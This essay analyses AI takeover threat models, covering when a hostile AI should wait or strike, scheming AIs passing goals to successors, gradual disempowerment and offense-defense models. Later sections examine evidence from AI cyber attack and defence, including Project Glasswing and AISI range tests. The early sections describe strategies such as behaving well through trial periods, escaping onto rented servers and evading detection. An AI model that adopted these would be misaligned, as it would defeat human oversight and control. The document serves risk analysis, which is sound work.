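If humanity's advantage in resources shrinks over time, a hostile AI has a reason to wait. Karnofsky compares it to a population before a revolution. People who hate their government mostly avoid hopeless attacks on it, then rise up quickly when they see a chance to act together and win. He expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but doubts they would be enough for people to prevent it.

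Waiting is risky for the AI as well. Its developer might retrain it, or replace it with a newer model that has different aims. People might also get better at detecting hostile AIs. Suppose the AI cares only about whether a takeover succeeds. Let p be its chance of success now, q its chance if it waits, and s the chance that it is still running, with the same aims, when the later opportunity comes. It does better by waiting if

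s × q > p

An AI might have a 2 percent chance of gaining power if it tries now and a 60 percent chance if it tries in two years. If it has a 10 percent chance of lasting that long, waiting gives it a 6 percent chance of success (0.1 × 0.6), so it has better odds if it waits. If it has only a 1 percent chance of lasting, waiting lowers its odds to 0.6 percent, so it does better to act now. Rapid replacement of models therefore encourages early attempts, most of which would fail. These failures could help people by revealing the danger while the AIs were still weak.

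Ord warns that a scheming AI that helps design its successor could pass on its objectives. Such an AI would lose little by being replaced, so s would in effect be close to 1 and it could wait. Ord also thinks that a sudden jump in progress could leave people without warnings. People met weaker versions of cars and guns first and learned from the limited harm they caused. If AI made five years of progress in one year, it could skip the stage at which it was capable enough to try something harmful but too weak to succeed.

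Ord is more hopeful if progress stays gradual. He expects the abilities of existing systems to make the danger plain to political leaders, who would then act to protect their own families and countries. In Karnofsky's scenario, people catch individual AIs stealing, lying or breaking into computers early on, but the world keeps using AI because each incident looks like a product fault. An early, failed attempt to gain power would help people only if they recognized it as one and were willing to give up some of the benefits of AI in response.

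### Losing control without a conflict

People could also close the power gap themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI attacks it or wants to. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can vote, buy and protest, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AIs can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after human interests.

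Taxation is one example. A government funded by taxes on wages needs a healthy and productive population. One that gets most of its revenue from oil can neglect its citizens without losing much income, and one that got it from AI companies might do the same. If it also had automated police and soldiers, it would have less to fear from a strike or an uprising. This could happen without any official deciding that citizens no longer matter, because each ministry and company only has to choose the cheaper or more effective option, and those that refuse fall behind.

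Kulveit and colleagues add that losing influence in one area makes it harder for people to resist losing it in others. For instance, voters might want to protect human jobs, but companies that no longer employ many people could spend their profits on lobbying and on AI-made media that change what voters think. The result might be closer to the outcome Bales describes, in which humanity has no influence over the course of civilization, than to dominance by a single AI.

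The weak point in this argument is the link between usefulness and power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they have much political influence in many democracies because they vote and own property. People could also keep their votes and their shares in AI companies after they stopped working. But pensioners live under governments that still depend on other citizens' work. Nobody knows how well voting and property rights would hold up if a government needed none of its people.

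A power gap would not keep an AI from dominance if people chose to give it control, and some of those building AI expect this to happen. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI laboratory who saw permanent rule by a benevolent AI as humanity's only likely future once superintelligence exists, and preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo found that this opinion was not unusual in San Francisco. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most AI companies and their leaders know that such a handover is deeply unwanted, but have no better plan.

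### Can institutions limit the power that AI receives?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep control by deciding what AIs may do. They distinguish capability from power, and think that safety depends mainly on preventing AIs from acquiring power. Organizations already have many ways to do this, such as restricting each system to the access it needs for its task, monitoring and auditing its work, and installing mechanisms that shut it down when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of controlling AI.

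They also expect organizations to be slow to hand over important work, because a system has to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. Organizations that move too fast can face legal penalties or lose out to competitors. In self-driving cars, for example, Waymo grew, while its competitor Cruise shut down partly because of safety failures. They predict that AIs will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If so, recruiting human allies would be harder than Karnofsky supposes.

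A trial period protects well against incompetence but less well against a patient AI. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would pass every test, because behaving well is how they gain responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Trial periods also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, in which AIs gain power because they really are good at their jobs.

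Some recent evidence suggests that AI adoption can be very fast. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month in the fall of 2026. The share of new mathematics papers whose authors acknowledged using AI rose from 4 percent in April to 25 percent in August. But researchers can check much of this work before relying on it, and mistakes in it rarely kill anyone, so the figures are compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that hospitals, courts and armies will adopt AI more slowly.

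Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster progress. Both sides agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that AIs should not make important decisions or control critical systems for now. A government loses little by following that advice while its officials are about as good as the AI. It loses much more once a rival's AI commands drones faster than any officer can, and limits on AI's power would then probably last only if the rivals agreed to them.

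## What is the offense-defense balance, and how could AI shift it?

The offense-defense balance is the amount of resources a successful attack takes compared with the amount needed to prevent it. How much protection people get from starting with more resources than an AI depends on this balance. If preventing an attack takes ten times the resources of carrying it out, people need more than ten times the AI's resources to be safe. If the attack takes ten times the resources of the defense, people could defend themselves even against an AI with several times their resources.

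### A ratio of costs

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war. The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the theory in 1978 to help explain why countries that only want to be safe may still fight each other. When attacking is easier than defending, each country feels more threatened by its neighbors and has more reason to strike before they do. Jervis considered both how much each side gets for its spending and how much a country gains by moving first. Most later writers treat the advantage of moving first separately.

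In 1998, Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3:1, which favors defense. A ratio below 1 favors offense. By an old rule of thumb, attackers on land need a similar ratio in troops, roughly three to one, at the point where they try to break through.

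A single ratio can mislead, because an attacker who needs $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses may not need exactly $6 million to overcome $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) therefore starts from a function F(A, D), the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. The function shows what ratio of investments gives the attacker a certain level of success, and how well the attacker does at a certain ratio. Both can change as the two sides invest more.

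For example, a wall along half a border does little good if the attacker can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as useful. France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but not along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it successfully invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders would plausibly have done better if both countries had spent twice as much.

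### A balance for each attacker, defender and goal

A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that the offense-defense balance depends on the attacker's goal and target. It says the most important misconception about the subject is that the balance belongs to the technology itself, as people often imply when they call a technology "offensive" or "defensive". In the essay's example, an imaginary country called Countryland considers three attacks with the same army. Taking half the territory of mountainous Nationplace would cost three times as much as defending it, a ratio of 3:1. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the small population would have to defend much more ground, and the ratio might fall to 1:1. For an attack on a third country with a long, exposed coast, the ratio might be 1:2.

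The balance also changes when the two countries switch roles. Suppose that Nationplace has built its forces for attack and Countryland's plains are hard to defend, so an attack by Nationplace costs only a sixth of what it costs Countryland to prevent it. This ratio is 1:6. Multiplying the two ratios gives what the essay calls the compound offense-defense balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below 1 means that both countries get more for their money by attacking. Countryland has to outspend Nationplace three to one to attack it, but six to one to defend against it. Each dollar Nationplace spends on defense offsets three of Countryland's, and each dollar it spends on attack offsets six, so Nationplace also does better by attacking, even though its mountains protect it well. The calculation can't be used to predict whether a war will happen, because it compares only what each side gets for its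 spending, and Nationplace might have nothing to gain from a war.

A conflict between people and a hostile AI likewise has two balances, one for the AI's attacks on people and another for people's attempts to shut it down. An AI that had just escaped onto a few rented servers would be easy to shut down once somebody found it. If it could also do damage easily, both sides would have reasons to act early. The ability to find and disable the AI could then matter as much to defense as better protection for people's computers.

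Improving one balance can make another worse. In the essay's example, Countryland builds fortifications that raise the ratio for an attack by Nationplace from 1:6 to 1:1, and the compound balance rises to 3:1. But Nationplace has secretly stockpiled a contagious biological weapon, which it never used for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The new walls remove that fear, so Countryland is safer from invasion but in greater danger from a pandemic.

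In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue that the same AI system can favor attackers in one field and defenders in another, depending on what it can do, who has access to it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has and what kind of society it enters. They still expect attackers to have an edge in many cases, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. For example, one person can make a fake video, but detecting such videos everywhere takes cooperation among many companies.

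### When both sides get stronger

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that technology can shift the offense-defense balance in three ways. It can create a new form of conflict, as computers made hacking possible. It can change how well existing forces perform, as machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders in the First World War. Or it can give both sides more of what they already have. AI could do all three, but they focus on the last, which earlier writers had mostly neglected. They find that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain at first and defenders gain later.

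Their model of an invasion shows how this happens. An army can attack at any of ten points along a border. To break through at a point, it needs twice the defender's strength there, and any force beyond that gets through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. Let one unit be the largest force that can usefully fight at one point. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. With two units each, 1.2 get through. With four each, only 0.8 get through, and with five each, none do. Larger forces eventually favor the defender because it can keep reinforcing every point after the attacker has reached the limit on how many troops it can use at each one.

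Software flaws follow the same pattern. A "zero-day" is a flaw that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's systems, and let A and D be the numbers that the attacker and the defender would expect to find with a given effort. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect to hold

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

zero-days. In other words, the attacker keeps the fraction of its discoveries that the defender has missed. With 100 flaws, two sides that each find one leave the attacker with 0.99 zero-days on average. If each finds 50, the attacker holds 25. If each finds all 100, it holds none.

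An attacker may need only one usable flaw, so the chance of having at least one can matter more than the average number. A simplified illustration makes the difference clear. Suppose there are n flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker holds a particular unpatched flaw with probability p(1 − p), because the attacker must find it and the defender must miss it. The chance that the attacker holds at least one is therefore

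1 − (1 − p(1 − p))ⁿ

For 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of unpatched flaws the attacker holds | Chance that the attacker holds at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 99% | 0.99 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The averages match Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, but defenders start to benefit much later when an attacker needs only one flaw. When both sides find 90 percent of the flaws, the attacker's average has fallen from 25 flaws to 9, but the attacker is still almost certain to have at least one. Defenders have to find nearly every flaw before they are safer than they were when both sides were bad at searching. A moderate improvement in AI could therefore help attackers even if a very large one would help defenders.

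The table assumes that both sides are equally good at finding flaws. If the defender finds 99 percent and the attacker only 10 percent, the attacker's chance of having at least one zero-day falls to 9.5 percent. Defenders who get the best tools first can therefore avoid much of the dangerous middle period. Defenders also benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. If the defender's AI found every flaw that the attacker's did, the attacker would have no zero-days, however many flaws the two found. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools may overlap more than human searchers do.

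Other simplifications favor defenders. The models assume that nobody adds new flaws, but developers who use AI to write more software may add them quickly. The illustration also assumes that a flaw is fixed everywhere as soon as it is found, but many organizations take a long time to install updates. On the other hand, attackers usually need more than one flaw to complete an attack.

Defenders don't always gain in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe's explanation applies only if a fully protected point is safe and the defender can eventually protect every point. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of success, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce one hit on average, and a hundred produce ten. Firing more interceptors at each missile would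 help, but the ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them because they would get in each other's way.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes another way for defenders to lose an advantage. Its model compares the harm attackers can do with a little more AI to the protection defenders gain from a little more. Attackers can use AI to strengthen their attacks and to undermine the defender's AI. Fixing a flaw removes it permanently, but adding a defensive AI may introduce new weaknesses. Undermining the defender's AI becomes more valuable as the defender installs more of it, so a defender who starts with an advantage can lose some of it by adding AI.

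### What AI could change in cyber conflict

Computer security has the longest-running debate about how AI affects the balance. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do, then considered how more capable AI might change each one. Lohn calls these assessments preliminary and does not try to decide which side is ahead overall.

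| Advantage of defenders | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| They design the systems that attackers have to enter | AI could give small organizations expert help and make more software provably secure, but attackers might trick a defending AI |
| They can limit possible damage, for example with backups and paper ballots | AI could identify risks that people overlook, but people might lose the skills and manual controls they need in an emergency |
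| They can watch their own networks | AI could examine far more data than people can, though attackers might learn to fool it |
| They can install as much computing power as they can afford | Defenders could run larger models than an intruder could use without attracting attention |
| Attackers have to get past every layer of defense | AI could add layers, but it could also add attempts to get through them |
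| They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | AI defenders could share discoveries widely, but AI could also multiply attackers |
| Attacks take time to prepare | AI could cut months of preparation to weeks or days, which would help attackers |
| Attackers risk retaliation | More reliable AI could make attackers bolder, while AI that misjudges people could start a wider conflict |
| Most attacks are illegal | AI would have little direct effect |

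| Advantage of attackers | What AI could change |
|---|---|
| They need only one success | AI would allow more attempts, so defenders would have to stop a larger share of them |
| They choose their victims | AI could leave fewer easy victims, but it could also produce more software to attack |
| They choose when to strike | AI could speed up both sides, and defenders might gain more because they are often slower now |
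| They choose their goal | An AI agent inside a network could pick the most useful target without waiting for instructions |
| Their targets are easy to find | AI might help defenders find attackers, who are usually much better hidden |
| Defenders have to keep systems running | AI could test and install updates faster, but users will not accept constant restarts |
| Defenders face more bureaucracy | Faster technology would help attackers more if approvals stayed slow, though AI could advise the officials who give them |
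| Many programs contain the same mistake | AI programmers could repeat a mistake more widely, or deliberately vary their code to avoid this |
| Many systems depend on a single component | AI could make systems more complex, but it could also help people find the components that matter most |

These arguments are mostly about criminals, terrorists and governments, and some change when the attacker is a hostile AI. The threat of prison or retaliation may do little to deter it, and it may have no country for its victims to strike back at. It would still have reason to avoid discovery, because people could shut it down. Defenders' access to computing power matters more here than in most cases. An AI that breaks into a network has to run a small model on its victim's computers or exchange data with a larger one elsewhere, and either may reveal it. Defenders don't have this advantage when the attacker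 can work on its own computers, such as by searching for flaws in software that anyone can download.

The best-known argument for offense, that attackers need only one success, is compatible with the best-known argument for defense, that attackers have to get past every layer. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that one critical flaw may be enough to cause damage, but that most attacks take several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has an 80 percent chance of completing each one unnoticed. The whole attack then has a 33 percent chance of success (0.8⁵). An attacker who can try ten times, with the same chance each time, has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the attacker is caught after the first failure, the chance stays at 33 percent.

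The consequences of failure are therefore crucial. A criminal gang in a country that protects it can fail hundreds of times and keep going, while a hostile AI that needs people to trust it may have only one chance. But the AI can try again if people mistake its attempt for a product fault, as in Karnofsky's scenario, or can't tell which AI was responsible.

A defender can be more capable than the attacker and still fail. Lohn imagines a superior defending AI that finds a million methods of attack and blocks them all. An inferior attacking AI finds only a thousand, but it can get in if any of them is not among the million. The defender is safe if the better AI finds everything the worse one would. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between kinds of software.

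Defenders can also slow attackers down. Many websites already lock an account after several wrong passwords, and a company could require a person's approval before any program deletes or encrypts many files. An hour's delay matters little to the company but would remove much of the benefit of an attacker's speed. CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works, concludes in its summary of his research that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers by using such delays, if AI can reliably do defenders' routine work and defenders keep up with new methods of attack. It adds that this is far from guaranteed.

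Government and company policies will affect the balance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists access to models, research funding and deployment standards among the factors. Hospitals and power companies, for example, hesitate to use AI tools for defense because there are no standard methods for checking the tools' quality, while attackers can use a tool that often fails. How much this difference matters depends on the setting. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) pitted AI agents against each other under identical conditions and found no significant advantage for attack once defenders also had to keep their services running.

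### Has the balance ever changed much?

All this may exaggerate how much a new technology can shift the balance. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the blogger Maxwell Tabarrok observes that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor become overwhelming. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without any noticeable increase in biological attacks. The share of the population killed in war varied greatly from year to year but showed almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers.

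Death rates are a poor measure of the balance, however. Strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the trenches of the First World War, while a neighbor that is easy to conquer may surrender quickly with few deaths. Stable results can also hide large shifts in the balance. A reader of Tabarrok's essay gives the example of public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, which lets two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. It gave defenders an enormous advantage, and people responded by putting much more of the economy online. The share of the internet that criminals endanger may have stayed small only because people put online what they could protect.

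Tabarrok offers a better explanation of stability in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*. The more valuable a target is, the more its owner can afford to spend on protecting it. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, but they did not bring a lasting wave of assassinations, because the Secret Service bought armored cars and put presidents behind bulletproof glass. Similarly, if $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any countermeasure that cost less than losing its carriers.

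This is a good reason to distrust forecasts in which attackers improve and nobody else does. But it holds only if an affordable countermeasure exists and defenders have time to install it. One reader replies that such a balance survives when changes are slow relative to how quickly each side adapts, and breaks down when they are fast. Foxes and rabbits can coexist for a long time in open country, where rabbits have places to hide, but predators in a small sealed container may eat all their prey.

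If a hostile AI could use a brief advantage to become dominant, a good defense that was still a year away would come too late. Many conquered societies never regained their independence, even though other countries later learned to resist the weapons that had defeated them. A long-run average that includes the survivors is a poor measure of the danger to any one society, and if humanity as a whole were defeated, no other society would be left to learn from it.

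The idea that every attacker is also a defender may not fit an AI either. A country that invents a new weapon has to worry that its enemies will copy it, but an AI might use a weapon that can't harm it, such as a disease. It would still have to defend its computers, electricity supply and any people it depended on. But it could be vulnerable in different ways from its opponents, and Tabarrok's historical evidence comes almost entirely from conflicts between people with the same vulnerabilities.

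History is therefore a modest reason to doubt that the balance will undergo a sudden, lasting change. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that attackers could get ahead for a short period, and the models of software flaws suggest that AI could cause such a period before it helps defenders.

### Is winning in one domain enough?

Even if AI favors defense in most fields, a hostile AI could look for one where offense has the advantage. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, because defenders have to protect many weak points while an attacker needs to succeed at only one. The Course Correct likewise suggests that people may need to worry about any single conflict that strongly favors offense, because a rogue AI could exploit it. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) gives an imbalance between offense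 and defense as one reason powerful, well-behaved AIs might fail to stop hostile ones.

The argument is valid if success in one domain is enough for dominance. Suppose an AI could take over the world through any of five domains, and defenders have a 95 percent chance of stopping it in each. If these chances are independent, defenders stop it in all five only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). Averaging across the domains would give 95 percent, which overstates how safe people are.

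But having many weak points doesn't by itself mean that attackers will win. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models also assume that one opening is enough for an attacker to have some success, but defenders still win in the end if they can afford to close every opening. In a ground war, an invader has to break through at only one place along the border, yet defenders have traditionally had the advantage. Having to protect many points makes defense more expensive, but people begin with far more money than a new AI.

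It is also unclear whether winning in any single domain would be enough for a takeover. A pathogen might kill a large part of humanity without giving the AI control over the survivors. A successful cyberattack might give an AI money and secrets but leave armies and power stations in human hands. If a takeover required success in three domains, and the AI had an independent 50% chance in each, it would succeed only one time in eight. Defenders would have the advantage in that case because they could prevent the takeover by holding any one of the three.

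However, an advantage in one domain can lead to advantages in others. NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, gives the example of a temporary electronic advantage that disables air defenses and allows a much more destructive air attack. An AI that broke into enough computers might likewise disrupt communications, take over drones or blackmail officials. Lohn notes that cyberattacks could in principle lead to disasters in almost every other domain. Because winning in one domain could help an AI win in several, multiplying its chances in each as if they were independent would greatly underestimate the danger.

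Defenders can use the connections between domains too. If an AI is winning in cyberspace, people can respond outside it by cutting the power to its computers or arresting those who help it. They can also limit in advance how far a digital defeat could spread, by keeping nuclear weapons off the internet and elections on paper so that hacking alone can't directly control them. These barriers weaken when people replace manual controls with AI, or when the officials who could order a shutdown get all their information through computers that the attacker controls.

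## Has AI helped attackers or defenders more in computer security?

Computer security offers the best evidence so far on whether AI favors attack or defense, because companies publish the flaws they fix in their software, and governments and security firms publish lists of the flaws attackers have used. In 2026, some companies also received an AI far better at finding flaws than anything their competitors had, so we can compare the two groups.

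### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos can find software flaws and work out how to exploit them with little human help. The twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, were to use it to protect their own software and open-source software. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organizations followed in June.

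Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared the launch partners and IBM with 267 Chinese companies. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025, so none of them could get Mythos at any point. Mosk counted the flaws that each company disclosed every month from October 2025 to September 2026, roughly six months before the launch and six months after it. He then compared how much disclosures grew in the two groups:

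effect of access = average change at companies with access − average change at Chinese companies

Both changes are measured in logarithms of one plus the number of flaws. Using logarithms compares rates of growth, and adding one lets months without disclosures count. The effect was 0.784, so companies with access disclosed about 2.2 times (e^0.784) as many flaws as they would have if they had followed the Chinese trend. That is about 36 more flaws a month for each company, on top of an earlier average of 29.

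The comparison would mislead if the two groups had already been diverging, or if China had told its companies to disclose less. Mosk found no sign of either. When he pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared. He also compared the Glasswing companies with 26 large companies outside China, and the effect shrank to about 40 percent. But he had to end that comparison in May because some of the 26 might have gained access after that. The effect relative to Chinese companies was also smaller in those early months.

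Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, and the companies found more flaws of every type, including those that no automatic test can confirm. Before it had access, an average Glasswing company published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, compared with 32 afterward. Despite the extra work, companies took no longer than before to fix the flaws that outsiders reported to them.

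### Fewer exploited flaws, or just more flaws?

Finding a flaw makes people safer only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. Disclosure can even help attackers by telling them about a weakness that many users have not yet fixed. Before the launch, attackers had exploited about 1.4 percent of the Glasswing companies' flaws by a month after disclosure. Mosk found that this share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese companies. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already using on the day of disclosure.

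However, both before and after the launch, the Glasswing companies disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share fell because the companies disclosed more flaws overall. If attackers exploit two of 100 disclosed flaws, the share is 2 percent. If they exploit two of 300, the share is 0.7 percent, but they have just as many working ways in.

How companies learn about flaws also lowers the share almost automatically. They discover many of the most dangerous flaws because somebody is already attacking their customers, while an AI that reads code mostly finds flaws that nobody is using yet. With only 13 companies in the group, Mosk regards even the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established".

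If Mythos is finding flaws before attackers do, the number of exploited flaws should eventually fall too. Six months may be too short to see this, since attackers probably prepared most of that period's attacks before the launch. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks on these companies, but exploitation is too rare to rule out a moderate rise or fall.

These figures contain some good news for defenders. Researchers often publish code showing how to exploit a flaw, and the amount of this code grew about as fast as disclosures. Attackers therefore had far more flaws to choose from, but there is no evidence that they used more of them. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the flaws they expect to bring the largest return. If so, attacks that take less effort could remove part of this protection.

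### What a count of disclosed flaws leaves out

Nobody knows how many flaws remain. Finding twice as many helps defenders greatly if it removes most of the flaws in a program, but it may barely hinder an attacker if thousands are left. In the earlier simple model of software flaws, an attacker who needs only one flaw can do well until defenders have found nearly all of them.

Companies also disclose only some of the flaws they find. According to The Hacker News (2026), Glasswing had uncovered more than 10,000 serious flaws among about 50 partners by late May. The extra disclosures that Mosk measured at 13 companies came to only about 470 a month. He notes that most of the 10,000 were still undisclosed in May, so companies may have a large backlog of known flaws they have not yet fixed. In that case, his finding that repairs did not slow down applies only to the flaws that were disclosed.

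The record also leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept secret, and attacks that nobody has noticed. Mosk could not observe whether users installed the fixes that companies released.

Many attacks do not need a software flaw. In the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during tests of their hacking ability. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that most of them got in by basic means, such as using login details left exposed. A company that fixed every flaw in its software could still be open to this kind of attack.

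Finally, attackers did not have Mythos during the period Mosk studied, so his results are evidence of what happens when defenders get a powerful AI first. To see what happens when both sides have one, we have to look at contests and more recent attacks.

### Contests between machines

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested defense alone. In the final round, in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that searched open-source programs for flaws and repaired them without human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws the organizers had planted (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent). These totals combine the results of all seven systems, so an organization that used only one should expect to find fewer flaws.

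Nobody attacked the programs during the competition, so it tested how much automated defenders could repair, not whether they could beat attackers. Together, the seven systems still left 27 planted flaws unpatched. But they were built in 2025, and Mosk's results suggest that automated flaw-finding has improved greatly since.

*Cybersecurity AI* tested AI agents that attacked and defended at the same time. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable computers and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other's. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all running Claude Sonnet 4. The results depend heavily on what counts as a successful defense.

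| What the agents achieved | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Attacker gained access to the other team's computer | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and its services stayed fully available | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and the other team never got in | 15.2% |

Defenders look far better than attackers if patching one flaw counts as success. But more than half of the teams that patched a flaw failed to keep their services fully available, sometimes because the agent broke something else. This is why neither side had a significant advantage under the two stricter standards.

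This result comes from only 46 teams, so it doesn't prove that attack and defense are equally easy. The defending agents also had an advantage, since they began with full control of their own computers, while the attackers knew only an address. Both sides were often ineffective. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, and the most common result was that neither team captured anything. Much stronger models might change the balance, but the lesson that an agent can easily fix a flaw and still do harm should last longer.

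### Why defenders can't use AI as freely

Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this problem central to a warning in September 2026. The NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and advises British organizations on security. Martin reports that Chismon argued defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

One reason is that attackers get clear feedback. An AI agent can see whether an attack worked and keep trying until one does. Defenders often can't tell whether they succeeded. If nobody breaks in during the month after a new security rule is added, the rule may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack to stop. This makes an AI agent that does defensive work hard to trust and improve.

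Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but defenders work on systems that are in use. A bad update could cut off everyone who works from home, and a badly chosen rule could stop a company from taking orders. Chismon observed that some company directors would see little difference between an attack that shuts down their computers and a defensive mistake with the same result, although "the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". Defense is therefore slower, because somebody has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

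These reasons apply to some kinds of defensive work more than others. Searching code for flaws, as the Glasswing companies did, is safe to automate because a person can check each finding and test each repair before customers receive it. It also gives clear feedback, since a flaw either exists or does not. Mosk therefore measured AI's effect on the kind of defensive work best suited to AI. Chismon was mostly concerned with protecting a working network, where the agent has to act on live systems. He recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as summarizing threat reports for human analysts, and giving agents more freedom where their actions are predictable and easy to reverse.

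His argument is weaker when the attacker is a hostile AI that must avoid being caught. Such an AI would also lack clear feedback, because an intruder can't easily tell whether a defender has noticed it and is quietly watching.

### From record patching to more attacks

Security companies had been warning of a shift even earlier. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reports on an August briefing by the threat intelligence team at Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing launch partner. The team was investigating an attacker who had used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at one company in less than ten hours, which it estimated would once have taken at least ten days. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks, and one incident is weak evidence of how common they are.

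The wider figures did not yet support the alarm. In his September report, Martin noted that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Officials took a similar view in early November, when the NCSC published its annual review. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, as saying that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Experts had not yet seen a matching increase in exploitation, though Horne expected a large rise in attacks.

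Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organizations in several industries had fallen victim to attackers using AI agents, often with cheap models that anyone can download. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run.

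The two November statements may be compatible. The earlier one concerned the surge in newly discovered software flaws, which attackers did not seem to be exploiting in greater numbers. The later one concerned attacks on weaknesses that security experts already knew about. The NCSC said organizations could have prevented nearly all of these attacks by following its ordinary advice. It also found the agents easy to detect, but warned that attackers might build stealthier ones.

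AI thus made attackers more productive first, but a test that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on December 1 suggests that it is starting to make them more inventive too. AISI, which tests advanced models for the government, spent five months building a simulated company network that followed much of the best security advice. Unlike its earlier networks, this one contained no deliberate weaknesses. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models did original research and built their own tools to take control of the network's most sensitive part in every run they completed. The better of the two, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

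The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. It was also smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. The test is strong evidence that AI can defeat good security that nobody is monitoring, but it isn't evidence that AI can stay hidden in a network that people are actively defending.

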